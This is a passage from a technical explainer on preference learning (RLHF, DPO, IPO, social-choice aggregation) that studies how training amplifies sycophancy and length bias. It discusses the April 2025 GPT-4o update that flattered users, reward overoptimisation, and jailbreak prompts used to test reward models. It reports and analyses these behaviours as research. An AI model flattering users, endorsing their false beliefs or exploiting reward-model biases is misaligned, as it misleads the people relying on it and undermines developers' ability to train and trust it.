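Agreement increases if and only if it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among responses sampled from the reference policy. The derivation isn't specific to sycophancy, so it also holds if A marks responses that contain a list or sound confident.

Since A is either 0 or 1, the result means that training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones.

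Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, and all responses of each kind have the same score. The score gap between the two kinds is then log(60/40), or about 0.405, and training multiplies the odds of agreement over correction by exp(0.405/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% | 2.2% |
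| 0.1 | 58 | 96% | 37% |

At β = 0.1, a policy that agreed with 30% of false beliefs ends up agreeing with 96% of them, although 40% of raters preferred the correction. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the reference policy is confident enough in its own knowledge that it hardly ever agrees with false beliefs. The last column shows that a 1% rate of agreement is low enough to protect the policy well at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1.

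Because real responses of the same kind vary in score, the strength of optimisation can affect whether agreement rises or falls, as well as by how much. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and agreement grows if agreeing responses have the higher average reward, which is the mean-gap condition. When β is small, the highest-scoring responses dominate the average of exp(r/β) for each kind, and the mean reward matters much less.

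The mean reward gap between responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user comes only from the labels on mixed pairs, which contain one of each. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, this gap equals the raters' log odds of choosing the agreeing response, averaged over mixed pairs.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mild and beat corrections 60:40, while the tenth is so fawning or so dangerous that raters choose it only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.02, so extremely weak optimisation would reduce agreement very slightly. At β = 0.1, the bad tenth has almost no weight, but raters' strong dislike of it does not reduce the weight of the mild responses. Each of those has 58 times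 the weight of a correction, and agreement again climbs from 30% to 96%.

Strong optimisation can also reduce agreement, even when agreeing responses score higher on average. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement rises from 30% to 34% at β = 2 but falls to 7% at β = 0.5, because stronger optimisation shifts more probability to the corrections that score 3.

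If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters badly, the theorem guarantees a positive mean gap only when the tilt in the labels is large enough to outweigh the misfit. For example, suppose the raters' and the model's probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the model is off by two percentage points on average. The average log odds must then be above 0.22 for the guarantee to hold. A uniform 60:40 preference is above that threshold, but a 55:45 preference, at 0.20, is not. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can represent any scores, and a policy that reaches the exact solution.

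### Testing the amplification

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three models.

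So corrections scored higher on most prompts. Even the 30–40% may overstate the preference for agreement, because the instruction to support the user also makes responses warmer and less hedged, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it is hard to say what a sycophantic answer to that would be.

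The team tested the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling, which multiplies each response's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. With N = 16, the top response's probability is multiplied by 16 and a median response's by about 0.0005. The team sampled from a different model than the ones that had written the test responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

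The same reward model both split the prompts and chose the responses, so a link is unsurprising. The test does show that a bias measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. It also suggests a plausible explanation for the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, who found that selection reduced some kinds of sycophancy. If a reward model scores correction higher than agreement on most prompts, optimising against it will reduce sycophancy on average but increase it on a minority of prompts.

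The experiment does not show whether the bias came from the raters, because the team measured it in finished reward models and did not compare it with the labels used to train them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It started restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

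Two posts describe what OpenAI knew before the release. Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the user comparison despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

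OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the later post, OpenAI says it believes the cause was a weakened main reward signal. It adds that each change had looked beneficial alone, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Neither post gives the weights of the signals, a measurement of sycophancy before and after, or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

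The explanation fits the arithmetic. If the main signal scores agreeing with a user's false belief 0.2 lower than correcting it, and a signal from users' clicks scores it 0.405 higher, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a combined gap of −0.08. At β = 0.1, training then lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 16%. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is +0.04, and the rate rises from 30% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a moderate change in the weights can reverse the direction of training while the main signal stays the same.

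OpenAI had also seen memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT recall earlier conversations, worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested a similar effect on 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without further training. A deployed model can therefore be more sycophantic than one would expect from its reward signals alone.

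The controlled comparison failed in the same way as the tests of the copied summaries. It measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it tested the model on users' approval, which was also part of what the model had been trained on.

### Correcting for length

A developer can try to remove a bias from the policy's training, the preference data or the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried all three for length. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred the result to the standard policy only 45% of the time. On the other two datasets, it hardly changed the length. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the reward no longer rose during training on WebGPT and Stack, because the policy had so little besides length to improve.

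Balancing the preference data addresses length bias earlier in the process. For each difference in length between paired responses, the team dropped pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Ranking accuracy, balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, all pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
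| Correlation with length, balanced pairs | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack. The new policy wrote shorter answers than the model it started from, and judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data did little better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still tracked length closely even though the data no longer favoured longer responses, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

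Another approach added artificial pairs in which a response to the given prompt is preferred to a response to a different prompt. These pairs train the reward model to use content. The correlation between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, while ranking accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. No other change to the reward model reduced the correlation without losing accuracy. The resulting policies still wrote longer responses than the starting model, and on RLCD they did worse than the standard policy.

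### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts an amount λ from every response that endorses one, where

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the 60:40 example λ is 0.405, exactly the score gap, and agreement stays at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest one, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced, so other behaviour changes as little as possible. Working out λ for each prompt would be too expensive, and they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts. Neither version reduces the sycophancy that the reference policy had to begin with.

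They did not train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement and determining that the user is wrong. Even a small error rate in detecting agreement is enough to undo the penalty. In the same example at β = 0.1, suppose one agreeing response in twenty goes undetected, perhaps because it endorses the user only by omission. The missed responses avoid the penalty and keep their weight of 58, so the overall agreement rate rises to 62%, and missed responses make up three quarters of the agreement. Shapira and colleagues expect such detection errors because users often imply a belief without stating it and soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality.

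Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model's choices less sycophantic without retraining it, by inserting a request for truthful answers into the text it saw before scoring a conversation. This suggests that the model could recognise the more truthful answers better than its ordinary scores implied. Both versions still fell far short of a perfect judge of truth. On the hardest misconceptions, when choosing among 4,096 attempts from a deliberately sycophantic model, the unmodified reward model left about 75% of the answers sycophantic, while a perfect judge would have left about 25%.

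### Changing who judges

If the bias comes from raters, developers could choose or instruct them differently. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, many examples and a trained group of knowledgeable raters, but expect some ambiguity to remain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person will tend to prefer answers that match their own mistakes. The large preference in Chatbot Arena for agreement with invalid moral claims would fit this conjecture, but nobody has yet isolated this cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend measuring how often raters prefer agreement, separately for valid and invalid claims, and reweighting the data before training, which again requires someone to decide which claims are valid.

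The alternative is to have a grader, usually a language model, judge answers by written rules. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this, since it avoids inheriting the raters' biases. But the rules can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasising criteria agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on the suppressing criteria. The effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at random moved sycophancy in both directions.

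Preference data can favor longer responses even without human raters. RLCD, whose pairs were not judged by raters, had the strongest tilt toward length of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied.

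## Losses that train the policy directly on preferences

Before 2023, developers who used RLHF normally trained a reward model on the labels and then a policy on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the policy on the preference pairs with a single loss. It needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy during training, so it is much simpler to run and uses much less compute. But it learns from the same labels and makes the same assumption about how raters choose, so random errors and rater bias still reach the policy.

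### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution under the KL penalty, in which the optimal policy is the reference policy times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

This turns the usual question around. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, we can take any policy and work out the reward for which it would be best. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

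r(A) − r(B) = β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

Putting this difference into the standard reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

The network can compute every probability in this formula directly, because the texts are already in the dataset. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward.

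If 70% of labels favour A over B, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of log(70/30), or 0.85. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy produces both equally often, the trained policy then produces A about 4,800 times as often as B, the same as with a reward model.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the same weighting as for a reward model, so a wrong label that contradicts the policy has a large effect on the update. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the policy could degenerate. Corrections for randomly flipped labels also apply, since they only change how the loss treats the gap between the two responses' scores.

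### When the two methods agree

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by writing the reward as β · log(π/π_ref). Rewards are defined only up to a constant for each prompt, and with the right choice of constant, any reward function takes this form for some policy π.

For DPO to end at the same policy as the two-stage method, the reward model must also be able to represent any scores and the policy any distribution. The reference policy must give every response nonzero probability, the comparisons must be plentiful and link all the responses, and reinforcement learning must find the exact optimum. Under these conditions, the two methods agree even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, because both fit the same wrong scores.

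No real project meets these conditions, but the first results were good. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's output to the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the team had barely tuned DPO. Performance on dialogue declined slightly late in training, and the team wondered whether this was overoptimisation.

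### Labels that all agree

Later in 2023, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected to the way DPO handles unanimous labels. Their general objective gives the policy a reward of Ψ(q) for a response that a share q of raters prefer to a rival, and subtracts the usual KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log odds. This is 2.2 when 90% of raters agree, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. It is infinite when everyone agrees, but the penalty stays finite. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the penalty for always writing A is only β · log 2.

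Suppose that pair has only one label, as most do, and it favours A. At β = 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 when the policy writes A 88% of the time, 0.05 at 95% and 0.007 at 99.3%. It reaches zero only when the policy never writes B. Increasing β to 5 doesn't move that minimum, though the loss already falls to 0.007 when the policy writes A 73% of the time.

A separate reward model has the same problem in principle, but in practice the gaps between its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can limit their effect. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates the point that removing the reward model also removes a source of regularisation.

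### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose using Ψ(q) = q, which never exceeds 1. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has a squared loss. If h is the difference in log ratios,

h = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

then

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

One label now has a finite target of 1/(2β), and going past it increases the loss. When a share q of labels favours A, the best value of h for A over B is (2q − 1)/(2β). The next table shows how many times as often the policy writes A as B at β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities:

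| Labels for A | DPO | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 4,800 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 |

Part of the difference is due to scale. Raising DPO's β to 0.42 would lower its second row to 7.4 and its third to about 180, but the last row would still have no limit.

The fixed target causes two problems. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that with one label per pair, every pair gets the same target, which is too wide for close pairs and too narrow for clear ones. The target is also relative to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 148. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a policy that fits the label perfectly still makes the rejected response more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not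 Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this in general.

IPO's optimum also depends on which responses the raters compared, because IPO scores each response by its average win rate against the rivals in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. If the rivals are A and B in equal numbers, their win rates are 60% and 40%. If nearly all the rivals are an answer C that loses to both almost every time, both win rates are close to 100%, and training barely shifts the policy toward A over B.

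### Testing the squared loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) explains the difference between the squared loss and the logistic loss used in DPO by their curvature. A strongly curved loss rises quickly on either side of its minimum, so a policy with a nearly minimal loss must be close to the best policy. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, so very different policies can have almost the same loss. The paper's bound on the distance from the best policy gets worse as the curvature falls, and also when the dataset contains few responses like those the best policy would write.

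One experiment compared the logistic and squared losses on Reddit summaries, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra language model as the judge. Both losses improved the summaries at about the same rate. Summary quality peaked after roughly 2,000 steps with both, then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed at its peak with the squared loss.

By the end of training, the difference in log ratios averaged 73 under DPO's logistic loss and 4.7 under the squared loss. At the β of 0.1 used for DPO, a difference of 73 implies a 99.9% probability that the recorded choice is preferred. Pairs of raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed on which of two such summaries was better only about 72% of the time, so the probability DPO learned was far higher than the labels justified.

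The evidence comes from one small model and one task, and a developer who stopped at 2,000 steps might have seen little difference. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the squared loss also corresponds to a less realistic model of raters, in which the share of choices rises linearly with the reward gap. The loss's advantage here was stability, since a wrong label can pull a pair only as far as the target. However, the strength of that pull has no upper limit if the policy starts far from the target.

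### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, took up the question the DPO paper left open. They trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. SLiC's loss stops pushing two responses apart once the gap reaches a set size. They measured quality as the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

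For all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With a small β, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. They declined while still seeing new pairs, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and declined less, with little or no decline for the largest model. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once.

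The team fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d grows than that it follows this particular formula.

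GPT-4 was not used in the training, so it is a more independent judge than a second reward model trained on similar data. However, the DPO paper had found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless it was also prompted to judge which summary was more concise.

The usual training statistics weren't an adequate substitute for a judge in detecting the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size. The loss value was no better as a guide.

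Response length accounts for part of the problem. The team measured how much of the variation in log(π/π_ref) response length could explain. The share was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it was higher for every model when a large β kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies on the simplest features that fit the labels. Penalising length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

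### Probability on responses nobody compared

DPO never scores a response outside its dataset, so its overoptimisation must work differently from the usual account, in which the policy finds unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with three responses. One label prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C appears in no comparison. If the reference policy gives A and B the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that writes A, B and C 45%, 45% and 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes them 5%, 5% and 90% of the time.

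IPO's squared loss has the same problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not the probability of either, so its KL regularisation can also fail. In a toy task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

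Agarwal and colleagues found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected summaries fell during training, far more steeply under the logistic loss. Some decline is normal because developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so moving away from it tends to make those responses less likely. In the Pythia experiments, the win rate at first rose as the chosen responses became less probable, and fell only after their probability had dropped much further.

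### When the policy cannot fit the labels

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies that found DPO weaker than training with a reward model. One reason may be that the proof that the two methods are equivalent assumes the policy can represent any distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, which limits the implicit rewards it can express.

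*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that, under this restriction, DPO finds the expressible reward closest to the true one, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The result can reverse the raters' preferences or lower the average reward, even with a uniform reference policy.

A small example shows how. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number θ, and training multiplies the three probabilities by 1, exp(θ) and exp(2θ) before rescaling them to add up to one. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so 73% choose A over B and 88% choose C over B. They never compare A with C. The first kind of comparison favours a negative θ and the second a positive one, so the more common kind wins. With β = 1 and unlimited labels:

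| Training | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons are A against B | 58% | 28% | 14% | 0.86 |
| DPO, 10% of comparisons are A against B | 4% | 17% | 79% | 1.61 |
| Reward model, then policy | 9% | 25% | 66% | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. This happens even though no rater was biased, and more labels in the same proportions would not change the result. In the third row, the average reward is high, but the policy has moved further from the reference policy than is optimal under the penalty at β = 1. A flexible reward model learns the right scores from either dataset, so the two-stage method produces the same policy from both. That policy still ranks B above A, because it can favour C over B only by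 doing so.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can fit rewards the policy can't express. In the example above, the two-stage method has an advantage because the reward model is flexible and the policy is rigid. If the reward model were the rigid one, DPO could well perform better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the difference between the methods, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation, to what each network can represent.

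*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim for reward models. If the assumed model is wrong by an amount γ, DPO's policy falls short by at least a multiple of γ, while the two-stage method with a large enough reward model falls short by only a multiple of γ². For γ = 0.1, those errors are on the order of 0.1 and 0.01. But the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, because it requires that the reward model can represent a function within a multiple of γ² of the true reward. For small reward models, the two methods deteriorate at similar rates. A larger reward model also can't correct a preference for length if the raters really have that preference.

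### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues show that the KL-penalised optimum departs from the raters' choices even when the reward is perfect and the policy can represent it. Suppose a prompt asks for a drink suggestion and 60% of raters prefer coffee to tea. A correct reward scores coffee log(60/40) higher than tea, and the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of coffee over tea by (60/40) raised to the power 1/β.

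| Coffee under the reference policy | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

The policy is guaranteed to match the raters' split, whatever it is, only if β is 1 and the reference policy was evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's choice practically disappears, preference collapse. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, so the calculation applies to it too.

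When researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference policy nearly always gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is the cause. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so 20 more tokens at 50% each make a response about a million times less likely. However, this result probably overstates the loss of opinions, because a policy can recommend tea in many wordings, and its chance of recommending tea is the sum of their probabilities, however small each one is.

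To match the raters' proportions, Xiao and colleagues looked for a term that depends only on the policy's own probabilities and makes exp(r), rescaled to add up to one, the optimal policy. The condition for an optimum becomes a differential equation, and its only solution, apart from terms that don't affect the result, is −log π. The new objective is therefore

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The second term averages to the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. In the drinks example, the ratio of coffee to tea is now exp(log(60/40)), or 1.5, whatever the ratio was under the reference policy.

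This is the ordinary objective with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every string of tokens the same probability, and nearly all strings are gibberish. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and fluent text scores low. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses with high enough probability under the reference policy, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

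The mismatch is the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's split on pairs of sampled responses. The revised method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model. Even 0.68 is large, since a policy that always chose the same response from a pair the reward model rated equally would score 0.69. In the run that reached 0.68, responses were also about twice as long as under the usual penalty, and their measured entropy was lower, even though the method rewards entropy.

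### Is matching the raters the right goal?

Rafailov and colleagues give the counterexample in the DPO paper that a model should know about a misconception half of all people hold, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer.

The case for matching is uncertain even there. If 60% of users want coffee, 40% want tea and the model can't distinguish between them, always suggesting coffee suits 60% of users. Suggesting each drink in proportion to its popularity suits only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Matching makes more sense where variety is valuable in itself, or where someone uses the model's answers to estimate what a population wants. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, but a model that reported the percentages would serve the chain better.

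Matching the split in the labels also reproduces raters' mistakes along with real minority preferences. If raters all want the same thing and 40% of the labels are mistakes, a policy that matches the split gives the worse answer 40% of the time, whereas a strongly optimised policy would nearly always give the better one. A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether a 60:40 split came from mistakes or real disagreement.

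## Disagreement that is not error

A 60:40 split can come from mistakes, real disagreement, or raters who had no opinion and picked an answer anyway. The standard loss fits the same score gap, about 0.41, in every case. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have argued that much of what the loss treats as noise isn't error.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of value, 40% prefer B by 5 units, and everyone labels truthfully. The labels favour A by 60:40, but average value favours B by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4. At β = 0.1, a policy that used to write both equally often will still come to write A almost every time. (The average assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone, which nobody can check directly.)

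Some random error would help, because raters with weak preferences would err more often. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with these values, the 60% who prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B choose it 99% of the time. B would then get 56% of the labels. This effect is limited because the logistic curve soon flattens as preferences get stronger. If the majority preferred A by 3 units, A would still get about 57% of the labels even if the minority preferred B by 50.

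### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This usually includes the rater's identity and the criterion the rater had in mind. The paper's example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their preferences leads the assistant to leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but a poorer student may miss information they need to pay for college.

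The reward model has to give each response one score, whatever the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard loss then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the upward and downward pulls on each score balance, which happens when

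E[σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = Borda(y)

where the average runs over rivals y′. The left side increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score every response separately. The identity itself goes back to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, where C is a slightly clumsier rewording of B:

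| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although 60% of raters prefer A to B, B's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than A's. At β = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either response would end up writing B about 21 times as often as A. Without C, A's score would have been 0.41 higher than B's. A near copy takes votes from the original when raters pick the best of several responses, but in pairwise comparisons it raises the original's score because the original beats it easily.

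Language models often produce near copies, since their samples tend to cluster around a few answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted loss that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but the result then depends on how similarity between responses is measured instead. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would also rank A first again. The fit then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

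One argument for Borda count is that it favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, though critics object that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that it ranks responses by average value when the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response. That condition fails for the grant information, which matters a great deal to some readers and hardly at all to others.

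No other fitting method would solve the problem in general. If the 60% preferred A by 5 units and the 40% preferred B by 1, truthful labels would be the same as in the first example, but A would now have the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also caution that average value may not be the right target, since it can give people with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

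Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the table above, the 60% who want A could falsely mark C as better than B. That would lower B's average to 40% and raise C's to 50%, so A would rank first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a method designed to limit what raters can gain by manipulating labels.

### A distribution in place of a score

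Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the loss for choosing A over B is

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to Thurstone's original model, with a separate spread for every response. If A's mean is 1 higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If A's spread is 2, the prediction drops to 69%. A divisive response can therefore have a high mean and still lose often. A second version replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed set of scores.

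They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, which has one group of labels for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Combining the two groups for training hides which criterion each rater used. They then collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. For each prompt, they paired a safe response with a harmful one and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher.

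| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scores higher | Ranking accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rows show results when each response is rated by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of the average. Without this rule, the new models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks, which succeeded 30.5% and 32.1% of the time. A helpful but harmful answer scores high on one criterion and low on the other, and the cautious rule uses the low score.

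The method also detected the mixture without being given any information that the data were mixed. In the version with means and spreads, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

This was an easy case because the disagreement came from two sets of instructions. The team compared scores for prepared responses and did not train policies in this test. Caution is right when people disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, but it could do harm elsewhere. Under the version with means and spreads, a wide spread always lowers the bottom 1%, even if it arises because a few people value the response highly. The Pell Grant information would probably do worse under this rule than under the standard loss.

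### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. It tests voting rules against axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. The first requires A to score higher than B if every rater prefers A. The second requires the fitted model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

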